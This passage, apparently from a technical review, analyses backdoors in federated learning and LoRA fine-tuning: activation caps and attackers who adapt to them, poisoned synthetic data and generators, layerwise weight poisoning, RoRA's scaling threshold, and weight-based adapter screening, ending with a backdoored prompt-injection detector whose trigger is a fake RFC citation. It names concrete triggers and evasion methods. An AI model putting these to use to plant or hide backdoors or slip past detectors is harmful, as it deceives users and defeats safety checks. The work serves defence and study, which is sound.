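Matching the original model's outputs still uses the false labels indirectly, because the original model has already learned from them. Its outputs on triggered pictures favour the target class, and the objective rewards caps that preserve those outputs too.

In the three-neuron example, suppose the server's data include one picture of a dog with the trigger. Lowering the third cap from 9 to 1 changes that picture's cat score from 10 to 2, which adds 8² = 64 to the first term, but shortens the cap vector by only 4.9. The lower cap therefore reduces the objective only if λ exceeds about 13, and each additional triggered picture raises that threshold.

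The rule for adjusting λ has a similar problem. When the caps make the model classify a mislabelled picture correctly, the model's measured accuracy falls. With 18 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures mislabelled, cutting attack success from 93 to 6 percent should lower measured accuracy by about 16 points, if the generated pictures behave like the test pictures. Bi and Li permit a loss of 10 percent, so the rule should have started loosening the caps long before attack success fell to 6 percent.

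Yet the reported results are good, and the paper does not explain why. The caps' starting values may have helped. MM-BD starts its caps high and lowers them, whereas Bi and Li start from random values. If those values were low, the caps would have blocked the trigger from the first round and might never have risen far enough to let it through. An experiment with different starting values and poisoning rates would show whether this explanation is right.

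Selecting cleaner data first would be safer. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) fitted caps with nearly the same objective on the 250 pictures per class from a poisoned training set on which the model's error was lowest, treating these as probably clean. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and 10 percent poison, the caps cut attack success from 93.79 to 28.13 percent, almost the same as with MM-BD's caps (28.07 percent). Retraining the final layer as well reduced it to 6.62 percent. Selecting many more pictures raised attack success again, probably because the selection included more poisoned ones.

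Taking equal numbers from each class also limits the damage from a bad selection. Triggered pictures all carry the target label, so at most 250 of the 2,500 could be poisoned. A server could also use fewer generated pictures and have someone check them by eye, since MM-BD's 20 per class comes to only 200 for CIFAR-10. This check would catch visible patches but not faint triggers. Nobody has tested whether caps fitted on so few generated pictures would suit the clients' real ones.

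### Faint triggers and attackers who adapt

Bi and Li tested only patch triggers against the foundation-model attack. MM-BD's results suggest that other triggers could be much harder to stop. One of its triggers was a faint chessboard pattern across the whole picture, which raises activations only slightly above their normal level. With 20 clean pictures per class, caps reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 99.9 to 1.8 percent but left that of the chessboard attack at 99.5 percent. With 500 pictures per class, the chessboard attack still succeeded more than half the time.

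*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by MM-BD's developers, addressed this by choosing caps that limit how far any class can lead the others, instead of simply making the caps small. Average success for the chessboard fell to 26.19 percent, with large differences between models. The team then ran each input through both the capped and uncapped models and flagged it if the caps sharply reduced the winning class's lead, which brought the figure below 1 percent. The method took about 274 seconds per model instead of 25 and used 50 clean pictures per class, so a federated server would again have to find clean data.

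An attacker who knows about the caps can also train a backdoor whose activations stay below them. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who had full control of training, repeatedly estimated the caps, and penalised activations that exceeded them on triggered inputs. As the penalty increased, attack success against their improved caps rose from 2.48 to 53.08 percent, but the uncapped model's clean accuracy also fell from 90 to 78 percent, which a careful user would notice. Comparing the capped and uncapped models still limited the success rate of the strongest version of the attack to 2.28 percent.

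*UNIT* (2024), a related method that fits a separate cap to each neuron on clean data, resisted attack better. In its test, the attacker trained the model to make triggered and clean activations as similar as possible, yet attack success with the caps stayed at about 1 percent. But the attacker did not train against the caps themselves, so the test was easier than Wang and colleagues'.

Both attackers differ from the one in the founding papers, who controls only a language model's prompt and cannot change how the server trains. A dishonest client can change that training. Withholding the caps makes its attack harder, but a client that knows the method could estimate them from its own data. Bi and Li did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

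### Will caps work on transformers?

Most foundation models are transformers, and many clients now fine-tune one directly, so results on ResNet-18 cover a shrinking part of federated learning. Bi and Li did not test text models either, although the founding papers attacked DistilBERT. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of their federated results.

*UNIT* provides the closest positive evidence, from a single test. Capping activations in the attention layers of a vision transformer reduced the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 5.78 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.23 points. The defender had clean data, and the test covered only the easiest kind of trigger.

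There are reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger's effect in these models mostly follows one direction in activation space, which can involve many neurons. The standard vision transformer they studied represents each patch of a picture by 768 numbers. A shift of length 10 spread evenly across them changes each by 10/√768, or about 0.36, which a cap on individual numbers would barely limit. The shift may also lower some numbers, which an upper limit does not prevent.

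Removing the whole direction from the weights worked much better. Across 33 models, it reduced average attack success from 97.7 to 6.7 percent and clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But Karayalçin and colleagues needed to know the trigger to find the direction, so they do not offer this as a practical defence.

In language models, the size of the signal depends heavily on what the backdoor does. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compared two backdoors in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, one that changed the sentiment of the model's answers and one that made it refuse requests. The sentiment backdoor's signal was two to four orders of magnitude stronger, so caps loose enough for normal use might stop that backdoor but miss the refusal one.

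### Cleaning or replacing the public dataset

The 2024 ablation suggests that distilling on clean data is a more direct remedy for image models, since the backdoor faded to about 10 percent when the server did this. Most work on distillation in federated learning still focuses on finding dishonest clients. For example, *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) groups the clients' models by similarity and distils only from those near the middle of the main group. If the public dataset is poisoned, those models have the backdoor too. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, places the responsibility earlier, with developers, who must make sure that the model generating their synthetic data is not compromised.

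The simplest way to clean the dataset is to look for false labels. The server could run a trusted classifier over the generated pictures and discard those that do not match their labels. Even counting labels might have exposed the poison in the original experiments. If the generator made 1,000 pictures of each CIFAR-10 class and the attacker relabelled 200 in each of the other nine, the target label would appear 2,800 times and every other label 800 times. An attacker could easily avoid this imbalance by generating fewer clean pictures of the target class. A filter would also have to catch most of the poison, since Fed-EBD still worked well with a quarter of the usual amount.

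Checking labels cannot catch poisoned pictures that are labelled correctly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, trained an image generator on data in which every picture of the target class carried a hidden trigger. Given an ordinary request such as "airplane", the generator produced correctly labelled pictures containing the trigger. Classifiers trained on these pictures learned to associate the trigger with the target class. On CIFAR-10, attack success ranged from about 60 to nearly 100 percent, depending on the trigger. These experiments did not involve federated learning, but a server that used such a generator would distribute the poison in the same way.

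Poisoning a large existing generator is harder. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, on one kind of triggered picture, the attack succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion compresses pictures and smooths out fine detail, which erases faint triggers. Lu and colleagues overcame this with a trigger designed to survive blurring and a training objective that keeps poisoned and clean pictures apart.

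Generating the dataset again would help only if the generator's weights are not compromised. In the founding papers, the poison comes from a malicious system prompt, so the same model with a clean prompt would produce clean data. In Lu and colleagues' attack, the trigger is in the generator's weights, so every new batch would contain it. An operator who cannot tell which case applies would do better to switch to an independently trained generator, or to real public data if any resembles the clients' data.

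The server could also keep the pictures and try to remove the triggers. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs each picture to disrupt any trigger, then uses Stable Diffusion to restore the lost detail. The restoration is guided by a separate model's description of the original picture, such as "church, tower, sky". The server does not need to know which pictures are poisoned. However, the method was designed for inputs to a finished model, so using it on a public dataset would raise new problems.

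Removing the trigger from an image of a dog labelled "cat" leaves the image mislabelled, so the server would have to correct the labels too. Otherwise, 18 percent of the CIFAR-10 dataset would train the model to classify other things as cats. Lu and colleagues' trigger, designed to survive blurring, might survive the first step. The restoration also relies on another downloaded image generator, which could add its own trigger if someone had tampered with it.

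## A backdoor in the weights of a model fine-tuned with LoRA

Cleaning the generated data does not help clients who download the foundation model and fine-tune it themselves, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. Most of these clients use LoRA, which leaves those weights frozen, and backdoors survive this training very well, even when the training data are clean. The experiments that show this involve one user fine-tuning one model, so we must partly infer what happens in federated learning.

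### Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that a backdoor in published weights, triggered by rare words, can survive someone else's fine-tuning. Spam filters were harder to attack, but in most of the sentiment tests, almost every text containing a trigger still received the attacker's label after fine-tuning, even if the attacker had never seen the victim's dataset.

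These early backdoors had a weakness, which is that a higher learning rate could remove them. Li and colleagues at Fudan University, a different group from the founding papers' authors, looked for a way round this in 2021. They observed that fine-tuning changes a network's last layers much more than its first. Ordinary poisoning measures the model's error only at the final layer, so most of the backdoor ends up where later training will overwrite it. Their method, layerwise weight poisoning, measures the error after every layer:

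loss = Σ [CE(F(ĥᵢ), target class) + CE(F(hᵢ), true label)], summing over the layers i

Here hᵢ is BERT's summary vector for a clean text after layer i, and ĥᵢ is the vector for the same text with the trigger. F is a small classifier that all layers share, and CE is again cross-entropy. The loss is low only if the first layers already react to the trigger.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, which nearly erased ordinary backdoors on SST-2, the layerwise backdoor still succeeded 56.5 percent of the time. The success rate was 51.0 percent when the attacker poisoned the model with a different set of film reviews, IMDB. When the team checked predictions at each layer after fine-tuning, the early layers still responded to the trigger, but the top few had begun to lose that response. The attack was weaker on long texts. IMDB reviews average 230 words, and when the attacker had poisoned the model on SST-2,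 one trigger word in an IMDB review worked 15.0 percent of the time. Ten trigger words raised this to 55.7 percent.

The same paper introduced triggers made of two words, such as "cf bb", neither of which activates the backdoor alone. A defender can test each of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary, but checking every pair would mean testing about 450 million.

### LoRA removes less than full fine-tuning

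Layerwise poisoning works because full fine-tuning barely changes the early layers. LoRA does not change the original weights in any layer, so an attacker may not need a special method. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary backdoors in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They poisoned three language models on IMDB and fine-tuned them on clean SST-2 data, either in full or with LoRA. The triggers were the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular grammatical structure. The table gives attack success rates in percent after fine-tuning.

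| Model | Word: full | Word: LoRA | Sentence: full | Sentence: LoRA | Grammar: full | Grammar: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63 | 99.70 | 68.24 | 100 | 67.88 | 79.32 |
| RoBERTa | 13.75 | 99.74 | 9.35 | 87.09 | 58.45 | 71.10 |
| LLaMA | 33.66 | 100 | 14.19 | 100 | 47.19 | 70.85 |

Attack success averaged 43 percent after full fine-tuning and 90 percent after LoRA. The gap was smallest for the grammatical trigger, but that result is the hardest to interpret. Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that such a trigger flips about a quarter of answers even in a clean BERT model, and Zhao and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for their own models.

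Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned LLaMA on the same dataset they later used for fine-tuning, the sentence trigger still worked 99.67 percent of the time after full fine-tuning. They suggest that training on familiar data changes the model too little to overwrite the backdoor. An attacker in federated learning would usually lack the clients' private data and have to use a substitute such as IMDB, so the results in the table are more relevant.

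A poisoned base model is also harder to deal with than a poisoned adapter, which a user can detach if they distrust it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a change to the base weights need not leave a separate malicious part to remove. The paper adds that researchers should test whether such a backdoor survives later fine-tuning rather than assume that it does.

### Is low rank to blame?

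The usual explanation for LoRA's poor record of removing backdoors is that its low rank may leave an adapter too few trainable parameters to undo them. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of two versions of P-tuning, which trains artificial prompt vectors instead of weights, seems to support this. On RoBERTa, attack success averaged 90.43 percent with the first version and 58.83 percent with the second, which has more trainable parameters.

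Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that rank is not the main cause. They split the frozen weights into a clean part and a poisoned part, so that the fine-tuned weights are

W′ = W_clean + W_pois + sBA

The adapter could defeat the backdoor by cancelling W_pois, and its low rank would not necessarily prevent this. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that a single direction in a language model's activations can represent a backdoor, and a very low-rank change can block a single direction. But clean training data never contain the backdoor's trigger, so training provides no signal for cancelling it.

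The adapter could also strengthen the evidence for the correct class until it outweighs the trigger. Luong and Chen study this possibility, which they call task dominance. They conclude that ordinary LoRA updates fail because the updates are too weak and point in the wrong directions.

### The threshold for forgetting

A matrix's spectral norm, which is also its largest singular value, measures its strength. It is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input vector. Luong and Chen use it to calculate how much a user must scale up an adapter before it is certain to outweigh a backdoor:

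s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the factor that multiplies the adapter's update BA, and s* is the threshold it must exceed.
- σ_pre is the spectral norm of the poisoned, frozen weights W.
- σ_Δ is the spectral norm of BA before scaling.
- ρ_bd is the strength with which W pushes a triggered input towards the target class, as a fraction of the strongest push possible for a matrix of norm σ_pre.
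- ρ_cl is the strength with which BA pushes a clean input towards its correct class and away from the target, as a fraction of the strongest push possible for a matrix of norm σ_Δ.
- ρ_tr is the most by which adding the trigger can change that push, as a fraction of the same maximum.
- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr, the part of the push that is certain to remain when the trigger is present.

The proof covers a linear classifier whose inputs have length 1. Let x′ be a triggered input and M the score of its correct class minus the score of the target class. The backdoor fails if M is positive. Let c be the vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, so that its length is √2. Then

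M = c·Wx′ + s(c·BAx′)

By the definition of ρ_bd, the first term is −√2 · ρ_bd · σ_pre. For the second, split x′ into the clean input and the change that the trigger makes. The clean input contributes at least √2 · ρ_cl · σ_Δ, and the trigger can take away at most √2 · ρ_tr · σ_Δ. Therefore

M ≥ √2 · (s · ρ_eff · σ_Δ − ρ_bd · σ_pre)

The right-hand side is positive when s exceeds s*. The paper makes a small error here by assuming that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, while the proof requires it to be at most ρ_bd. Treating ρ_bd as the exact strength, as above, fixes the argument.

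Suppose ρ_bd and ρ_eff are both 0.3, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 1. The threshold for the scale is then (0.3 / 0.3) × (20 / 1) = 20. In Luong and Chen's experiments, the scale was usually 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA. At a scale of 2, leaving out the common factor √2, the adapter's guaranteed contribution is 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, while the backdoor's is 0.3 × 20 = 6.

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so a backdoor could fail below it. In this example, however, a scale of 2 cannot be enough, because even an adapter that pointed in exactly the right direction would push with a strength of only 2, and 6 is needed. Between scales of 6 and 20, the outcome depends on how well the adapter's directions suit the task.

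### Does the explanation fit real models?

Luong and Chen measured both quantities in real networks. In the BERT and RoBERTa models, the updates' largest singular values were far below those of the pre-trained weights in every layer examined. The updates also overlapped slightly with the strongest directions of those weights, some of which may respond to the trigger.

They then took a LoRA adapter trained on a poisoned LLaMA model and increased its scale after training. Attack success stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales, then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. But at a scale of 128, clean accuracy fell too, so scaling up an ordinary adapter is a crude remedy. In Wei, Liu and Zha's image experiments, moving the weights further in the direction of clean training also weakened most of the backdoors they tried.

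The paper's explanation for the weak updates is less convincing. Luong and Chen argue that the poisoned model can already do the task, which leaves LoRA little to learn. This fits BERT, which classified 86 percent of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, but not LLaMA on SST-2. LLaMA's accuracy there began at 51 percent, barely better than guessing. LoRA raised it to about 96 percent, and the backdoor still worked every time.

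The theory also describes a single linear layer, while a transformer has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them. It explains the pattern in the results, but the formula alone is not enough to calculate a safe scale for a real model.

### RoRA: a stronger and better-aligned adapter

Luong and Chen's remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation or RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways, each of which targets part of the threshold.

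The first change makes the adapter learn more of the task. During fine-tuning, RoRA randomly switches off a tenth of the pre-trained weights (dropout). The model can no longer rely entirely on its pre-trained weights, so the adapter has to supply some of the evidence for the correct class, which should raise ρ_cl.

The second change steers the adapter away from directions that the pre-trained weights already use, since some of them may carry the backdoor. RoRA adds a penalty to the training loss:

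λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

A singular value decomposition of W gives U and V, whose columns are the output and input directions of W, and λ is usually 10. The penalty grows as B and A overlap with these directions, so reducing it should lower ρ_tr. The penalty works as intended only if U and V contain just the leading directions. The directions of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so penalizing all of them would only shrink A and B.

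The third change increases the adapter's strength after training. In each of the top three layers, RoRA sets

s = σ_pre / σ_Δ

which gives the update the same spectral norm as the original weights. In the numerical example, s would be 20, exactly at the threshold. The first two changes are meant to push ρ_eff above ρ_bd, which brings the threshold below this value.

The next table compares LoRA with RoRA on SST-2 and on CR, a set of product reviews. Each cell gives the percentage for LoRA, then for RoRA.

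| Model and trigger | SST-2: attack success | SST-2: clean accuracy | CR: attack success | CR: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 99.70 → 7.48 | 92.00 → 92.46 | 92.58 → 2.70 | 89.50 → 88.65 |
| BERT, sentence | 100 → 10.45 | 92.49 → 91.65 | 84.20 → 1.46 | 88.94 → 89.29 |
| RoBERTa, word | 99.74 → 6.49 | 95.71 → 95.99 | 99.93 → 7.28 | 92.26 → 93.81 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09 → 17.05 | 95.68 → 95.83 | 98.82 → 4.78 | 92.69 → 92.90 |
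| LLaMA, word | 100 → 2.31 | 95.94 → 93.74 | 100 → 4.37 | 92.39 → 92.77 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100 → 11.88 | 96.10 → 94.29 | 100 → 10.19 | 92.39 → 92.13 |

RoRA reduced attack success to 17 percent or less in all twelve comparisons, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.2 points. It used the same ranks as the LoRA runs (8 for BERT and RoBERTa, 16 for LLaMA), so its success is the best evidence that low rank is not the main obstacle. RoRA also did better than full fine-tuning in all but one comparison, the sentence trigger on RoBERTa and SST-2, where full fine-tuning reduced attack success to 9.35 percent. Each training step took 6 to 15 milliseconds longer than with LoRA, an increase of at most 17 percent.

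The figures probably overstate RoRA's performance somewhat, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for their own method and took the LoRA results from Zhao and colleagues. The gaps between the two methods are too large for this to explain them fully, but a typical run of RoRA might leave more of the backdoor in place.

Results were worse on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The sentence trigger still worked 60.06 percent of the time on BERT and 74.90 percent on RoBERTa. But CoLA is a poor test of a backdoor, because the target was label 0, which means "unacceptable" in that dataset, and a sentence with a stray "mn" is unacceptable anyway. An untampered model might well give the same answer, and Luong and Chen do not report how often one does. This may also be why full fine-tuning left attack success at 98 to 100 percent on CoLA.

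Most of the benefit seems to come from dropout. On SST-2, dropout alone cut the word trigger's success on RoBERTa from 99.74 to 10.34 percent, and the sentence trigger's success on LLaMA from 100 to 12.76 percent. The penalty alone reduced the word trigger's success to 13.42 percent on RoBERTa but left the sentence trigger's above 93 percent on both models. Defending against the sentence trigger on RoBERTa required the whole method, because dropout alone left its success at 65.68 percent.

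That reliance on dropout is a practical problem because the right rate is hard to choose. With LLaMA, switching off 5 percent of the weights instead of 10 left attack success at 54.13 percent, while switching off 30 percent reduced clean accuracy to 88.63 percent and made the backdoor stronger again. A researcher who knows the trigger can test which rate works, but a client who does not know it can measure only clean accuracy, which does not show when dropout is too weak to remove the backdoor.

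RoRA is also less reliable when combined with other forms of LoRA. It often improved these methods, but not as generally as Luong and Chen claim. With PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the largest components of W, the sentence trigger for LLaMA on CR still succeeded 94.39 percent of the time, compared with 98.75 percent without RoRA. Luong and Chen did not test layerwise poisoning or an attacker who knows about RoRA.

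### Catching triggers or editing the weights

RoRA outweighs the backdoor but leaves it in the frozen weights, so the backdoor returns if a client removes the adapter or trains an ordinary one for another task. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) raises a similar concern about a different defence, which projects suspicious directions out of one side of a LoRA update. It proves that further gradient steps can start to restore what the projection removed.

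Zhao and colleagues try to reject triggered inputs rather than remove the backdoor. They fine-tune a second copy of the poisoned model on clean texts with random labels. Because the labels are random, the copy's confidence on ordinary texts stays low. But this training does not break the link between the trigger and the target class, so the copy's confidence on triggered texts remains very high. The defence rejects any text on which the copy's confidence exceeds a limit, and a limit of 0.7 gave the best results.

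With LLaMA and LoRA on SST-2, this method reduced the success of the word and sentence triggers from 100 percent to zero, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The grammatical trigger still succeeded 29.04 percent of the time. In federated learning, each client could train its own detector without revealing any data, but it would have to train a second adapter. The method relies on a classifier's confidence, so it does not transfer directly to models that generate free text.

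A server that knows something about the trigger could instead edit the weights before sending them out. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* removes the backdoor's direction layer by layer without any training. That direction overlaps with the ones that make a model refuse harmful requests, so deleting all of it makes the model less safe. The method preserves the part involved in refusals. Across two model families and six attacks, it reduced attack success more than the alternatives tested, and it removed a code-injection backdoor completely. Most operators will not know the trigger and must first find out whether the downloaded weights contain a backdoor.

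### What averaging may do to the threshold

Luong and Chen trained one adapter on one dataset. A federated server averages many adapters, and no experiment has measured how this averaging affects the threshold. The following argument is an inference from their linear model.

The spectral norm of an average can never exceed the average of the spectral norms. For two clients' updates, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂,

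‖(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂) / 2‖ ≤ (‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖) / 2

The two sides are equal only if both updates have their strongest effect on the same input and in the same output direction. Updates from clients with different data will often differ in one or both, and their average is then weaker than the updates themselves.

Suppose two clients classify film reviews. The vector (1, 0) stands for a positive review and (0, 1) for a negative one, and the model outputs a positive score and a negative score. Client 1 has only positive reviews, and its update adds 1 to their positive score. Client 2 has only negative reviews, and its update adds 1 to their negative score. With semicolons separating the rows, the matrices are

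ΔW₁ = [1, 0; 0, 0]  ΔW₂ = [0, 0; 0, 1]  average = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5]

Each client's update has a spectral norm of 1, but their average has a norm of 0.5. If the attacker wants triggered positive reviews to be classified as negative, only client 1's update works against the backdoor, and averaging halves its effect. The alignment ρ_eff stays the same while σ_Δ halves, so the threshold doubles, from 20 to 40 with the values in the earlier example.

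A lower norm does not always raise the threshold, because the threshold depends on the product of ρ_eff and σ_Δ, which measures how strongly the update counteracts the backdoor. The average update's effect on any input is the average of the clients' effects. If both clients' updates counteracted the backdoor equally on a triggered review, averaging would preserve that effect. The alignment would improve as the norm fell, and the threshold would remain at 20. Averaging is therefore most likely to protect a backdoor when clients hold different classes, so that an update that helps with one client's inputs does little for another's.

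The outcome is worse if the server averages the A's and B's separately instead of the products BA, because this mixes different clients' factors, as Peng and colleagues describe. In the film-review example, B₁ is the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), while B₂ and A₂ are (0, 1). Averaging them separately and then multiplying gives the matrix [0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]. Its spectral norm is also 0.5, but it adds 0.25 to both scores of every review. It therefore favours neither class, so no amount of scaling would make it overcome the backdoor. Real clients begin each round from the same A and B, so the mixing does less harm than in this example.

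Repeated rounds may offset some of the weakening, because changes shared across clients can add up. A server could also apply RoRA's rescaling after the last round. In the example, it would set s to 20 / 0.5 = 40, which exactly restores the lost strength. But rescaling cannot fix an update that points in the wrong direction, and it would amplify any errors caused by differences between the clients' updates.

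Some federated methods already use a larger scale for other reasons. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning*, argue that averaging reduces the variance of the adapters' entries and that the scale should compensate for the number of clients, N:

s = α√(N/r)

Here α is a user-chosen constant and r is the rank. With α = 16, rank 8 and 100 clients, s would be about 57 instead of the usual 16/8 = 2. In tests with three clients and LLaMA2-7B, this scaling made training converge faster, especially at high ranks. Huang and colleagues did not study backdoors, and a large scale during training may not have the same effect as rescaling afterwards, because the adapter can produce the same output with a smaller BA, so the product of s and σ_Δ need not grow. When Luong and Chen trained RoRA with α = 128 and rank 8, which gives a scale of 16, attack success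 on RoBERTa rose to 69.2 percent.

### Adapters of different ranks

Mixed ranks affect the threshold differently. When the server cuts the averaged update down to fit a low-rank client, it keeps the largest components, so a client of rank 4 and a client of rank 16 receive updates with the same spectral norm. But the low-rank client loses the smaller components, and if those support the correct class on a triggered input, its ρ_eff will be lower and its threshold higher. The same poisoned model could then remain dangerous for clients with weak machines after other clients' updates had outweighed the backdoor.

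Averaging also weakens the smaller components for everyone. Wu, Hu and colleagues (*Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, 2026) found that almost all of the shared update's energy, the sum of its squared singular values, ends up in the components that every client can train. Suppose five clients have ranks of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. Only the last client trains components 49 to 64, but the server still averages them over all five clients. If local training does not rebuild them, they shrink to a fifth of their size in one round and to less than 1 percent in three.

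Wu and colleagues correct this dilution by dividing each group of components by the number of clients that trained it, which improved accuracy in their tests. The same correction might help an adapter outweigh a backdoor if the useful evidence is in the higher components. If the evidence is in the components that all clients share, the correction would make little difference, because averaging does not dilute those in this way.

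### The nearest federated experiments

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts a backdoor in the base weights and then fine-tunes the model with federated LoRA at mixed ranks. The closest is *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025), which started from a clean vision transformer and let dishonest clients insert the backdoor. One hundred clients, five of them dishonest, trained the model to recognise types of land in satellite images, with ten clients sampled in each of 1,500 rounds. The dishonest clients took part only during the first 30 or 200 rounds, and all clients in a run used the same rank of 2, 8 or 32.

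Once the attackers had fully implanted the backdoor, it lasted longer after they left if the rank was lower. This does not necessarily contradict Luong and Chen's view that rank matters little, because the backdoor here was in weights that clients go on training, whereas a poisoned base model keeps it in weights that standard LoRA never changes. The result is therefore little evidence of how rank would affect a poisoned base model, and the experiment did not mix ranks.

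Other researchers have used malicious weights in federated LoRA to steal data. In *MineGrad* (2026), a dishonest server sends clients a tampered pre-trained model and adapters, which let it reconstruct their training examples from the updates they return. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a server that tampers only with the adapter at the model's embedding layer. Like a backdoor in the base weights, both attacks depend on clients accepting a model without checking it, but neither paper measures whether a trigger still works after training.

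There is also some evidence that clean training can weaken a backdoor in a federated language model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server planted a backdoor during federated training, and a client gradually suppressed it with extra fine-tuning on its own clean data.

Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could give one of Zhao and colleagues' poisoned LLaMA models to clients with LoRA ranks from 4 to 64, vary how much the clients' data differ, and measure attack success for each client. Recording the strength and direction of the averaged update in every round would show whether disagreement between clients protects the backdoor. The test should also include an untampered model trained the same way for comparison.

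## Screening models and adapters before training begins

Standard LoRA leaves a backdoor in the base weights untouched, so the best time to find it is before any client starts training. Adapters are easier to check than full base models because an adapter's files show exactly how it changes the base model, while there may be no clean original to compare a full model with.

### Checking where the files came from

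The easiest check is to confirm that the files came from their stated publisher. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and altering a single weight changes it. If the publisher lists the hash, anyone can compare it with the hash of their download to confirm that the files match. This detects a copy of a well-known model that an attacker has altered and uploaded again. It does not detect a backdoor that the publisher planted or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data. The check should also cover the chat template, where an attacker can hide instructions without changing the weights.

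In federations with mixed hardware, a client that receives a compressed copy of the model cannot check it against the original model's published hash. A client with a large enough machine could compress the verified original itself and compare the results, provided that the compression always gives the same output.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can hide malware in model files that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights because it contains no code.

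### Reading an adapter's weights

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in an adapter without running the model. They expected a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the input contains "cf", to dominate the adapter's update and leave a recognisable pattern in its weights.

The attention mechanism in each transformer layer uses four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. For each one, the method reconstructs the adapter's update, ΔW = BA. It then calculates five statistics from the update's entries and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which measure the strength of its separate components:

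- The largest singular value, σ₁.
- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the update.
- The concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the strongest component's share of the total.
- The entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is component j's share of the total. It is highest when all components are equally strong.
- The kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

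For example, an adapter of rank 4 might have singular values of 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. Its concentration is 3/10 = 0.3, and its entropy is 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39. If a backdoor changed the values to 7, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration would rise to 0.7 and the entropy would fall to 0.94.

The method computes five statistics for each of four projections, giving a signature of 20 numbers. It takes them only from the 21st layer, because late layers separated clean from poisoned adapters best. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), each using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

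All three detectors were 100 percent accurate on new adapters, but the test sets contained no new kind of attack. Each set had 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers (the rare word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates (1 to 5 percent) as the adapters used for fitting. The clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for fitting. The paper's abstract says that the test adapters included code and classification tasks, but the paper's breakdown of the clean test adapters lists neither.

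The result therefore shows that the detectors recognise further examples of two known attacks. None of the 50 clean adapters triggered a false alarm, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 percent, even for similar adapters. The paper also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to evade it by spreading the backdoor over more components.

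Part of the pattern may come from the word that the backdoor produces. In Llama adapters with a poisoning rate of 5 percent, a word related to "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average among the words favoured by the strongest component of one projection. No such word reached the top 20 in clean adapters. A backdoor that flips a label might leave a different pattern.

### Probing an adapter's behaviour

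In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested adapters mainly by running them. The adapters turned a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. The backdoor made it classify a malicious prompt as harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs was still about 96 percent.

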